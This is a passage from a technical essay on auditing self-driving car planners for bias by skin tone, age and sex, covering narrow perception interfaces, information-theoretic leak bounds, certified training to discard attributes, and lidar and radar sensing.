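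A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting what the planner receives, as modular designs do. Suppose the perception system $g$ turns the camera image into a short message, such as each road user's position, velocity and class, and the planner sees nothing else. If

$$g(s(a,z))=g(s(a',z)),$$

the planner receives the same message in both cases, so it must respond in the same way. This holds for any planner, however it was trained, and the auditor doesn't need to examine its weights.

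Information theory extends the argument to messages that reveal a little. Let $A$ be the attribute, $M$ the message and $Y$ the action. Because the planner computes $Y$ from $M$ alone, apart from any random numbers unrelated to $A$,

$$I(A;Y)\le I(A;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other on average. If the message contains no information about skin tone, neither does the braking.

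But even a small leak can matter. If half of all pedestrians have dark skin, knowing whether a particular pedestrian does is one bit of information. A message that reveals only 0.01 bits of this can still let the car stop for 56% of one group and 44% of the other. Ruling out a gap of even one percentage point requires a leak of less than about 0.00007 bits. The auditor should also measure the leak in matched scenes, so that differences in where people cross aren't counted.

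### What still gets through

The most obvious leak is perception error. A detector that takes longer to find dark-skinned pedestrians also sends its message about them later. Many detectors also attach a confidence score to each object. If that score is systematically lower for dark-skinned pedestrians, a planner that receives it can respond to skin tone indirectly.

Many systems also send the size of the box around each person, and its height reveals age and, to some extent, sex. Suppose men are on average 13 centimetres taller than women, and height within each group has a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. A planner given exact heights could classify people's sex correctly 82% of the time. Measurement error with a standard deviation of 17 centimetres would reduce that to 64%. Sending only "below 1.2 metres" or "above 1.2 metres" would conceal most of the difference between men and women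 but still identify most young children.

A single velocity reveals little about a person, but a planner that stores the last few seconds of data can detect a slow or uneven gait, which can indicate old age or a disability. If the message uses map coordinates, the planner can also learn to drive differently in different neighbourhoods, so it is safer to send positions relative to the car and the lane.

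Classes such as "child" or "wheelchair user" directly encode a protected attribute. Removing them would be a poor solution, because the planner needs information about when to take extra care. A developer could replace them with predictions of how fast the person is likely to move and how suddenly they might change direction. These predictions could introduce a bias of their own, but the auditor could compare them with what people actually did.

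If the planner is small enough to verify, it may be better to keep the class as an input. The auditor can then try to prove that changing "adult" to "child" never makes the car brake later, whatever the positions and speeds. This property allows the car to brake earlier for children, but it rules out less than full independence from the class would.

### What an end-to-end model gives up

An end-to-end driving model has no short message to inspect. Even in Gagvani and colleagues' small network, the 384 numbers can hold 6,144 bits at 16 bits each, and a rough description of skin tone needs only one or two. If a probe finds no skin tone in those numbers, that is much weaker evidence of its absence than a message too short to hold it would be.

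Restoring the interface removes useful information. A planner that receives only position, velocity and class can't adjust for whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone or waving the car through. It may therefore brake too late for some people and too often for others, whatever their skin tone.

A narrow message is also less secure if developers train perception and planning together. If skin tone helps predict what the human drivers in the recordings did, training could teach the perception system to encode it in the last digits of a position, for example 20.013 metres for one pedestrian and 20.017 for another. Training perception separately, only to measure positions accurately, doesn't reward this encoding. Rounding every position to the nearest 10 centimetres removes most of the precision that could carry it.

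### Training a network to discard an attribute

A developer who wants to keep an end-to-end model can train it to ignore the attribute. Peychev and colleagues generated versions of each training face with different skin tones and penalised the network for the largest difference between its internal representations of those versions. This raised the share of faces they could certify from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy at detecting smiles fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%.

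Simply adding the generated faces to the training data raised the certified share to 12.2%. Under the other definition of a skin-tone change, the same step reached 90.3%, compared with 98.8% for the full method. Adding edited pedestrians to the training data may therefore achieve much of the benefit with little effort, but how much depends on how one defines the change.

Finer decisions were harder to certify. On another face dataset, the team chose race as the attribute and trained networks to estimate age. They could certify 95.0% of faces when the network decided only whether someone was over 30, but 65.9% when it chose among all the age groups. A planned trajectory is a much finer output than an age group, so a driving model would probably be even harder to certify.

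Training a network to ignore a feature can also remove information it needs. Peychev and colleagues made a network insensitive to whether a face looked young, which would be dangerous in a car that should recognise children. Skin tone is a better candidate for removal, but a developer would still have to check that the retrained network detects everyone at least as early as before.

### Lidar and radar

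Lidar and radar don't record visible colour, so a planner that learns about pedestrians only from them has little access to skin tone. Lidar does measure how strongly a surface reflects its light, but most car lidars use near-infrared light, which dark and light skin reflect much more similarly than visible light. Fabrics can still differ in how strongly they reflect it.

Both sensors reveal other attributes. Lidar measures the shape of a body, which can show height, a wheelchair or the outline of a long dress. Radar measures how fast things move towards or away from it, including swinging arms and legs, so it can pick up gait. The car still needs cameras to read traffic lights and brake lights, and the developer would have to keep those images from influencing how it responds to pedestrians. Detecting pedestrians without cameras could also delay braking for everyone, because lidar may return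 only a few points from a distant person.
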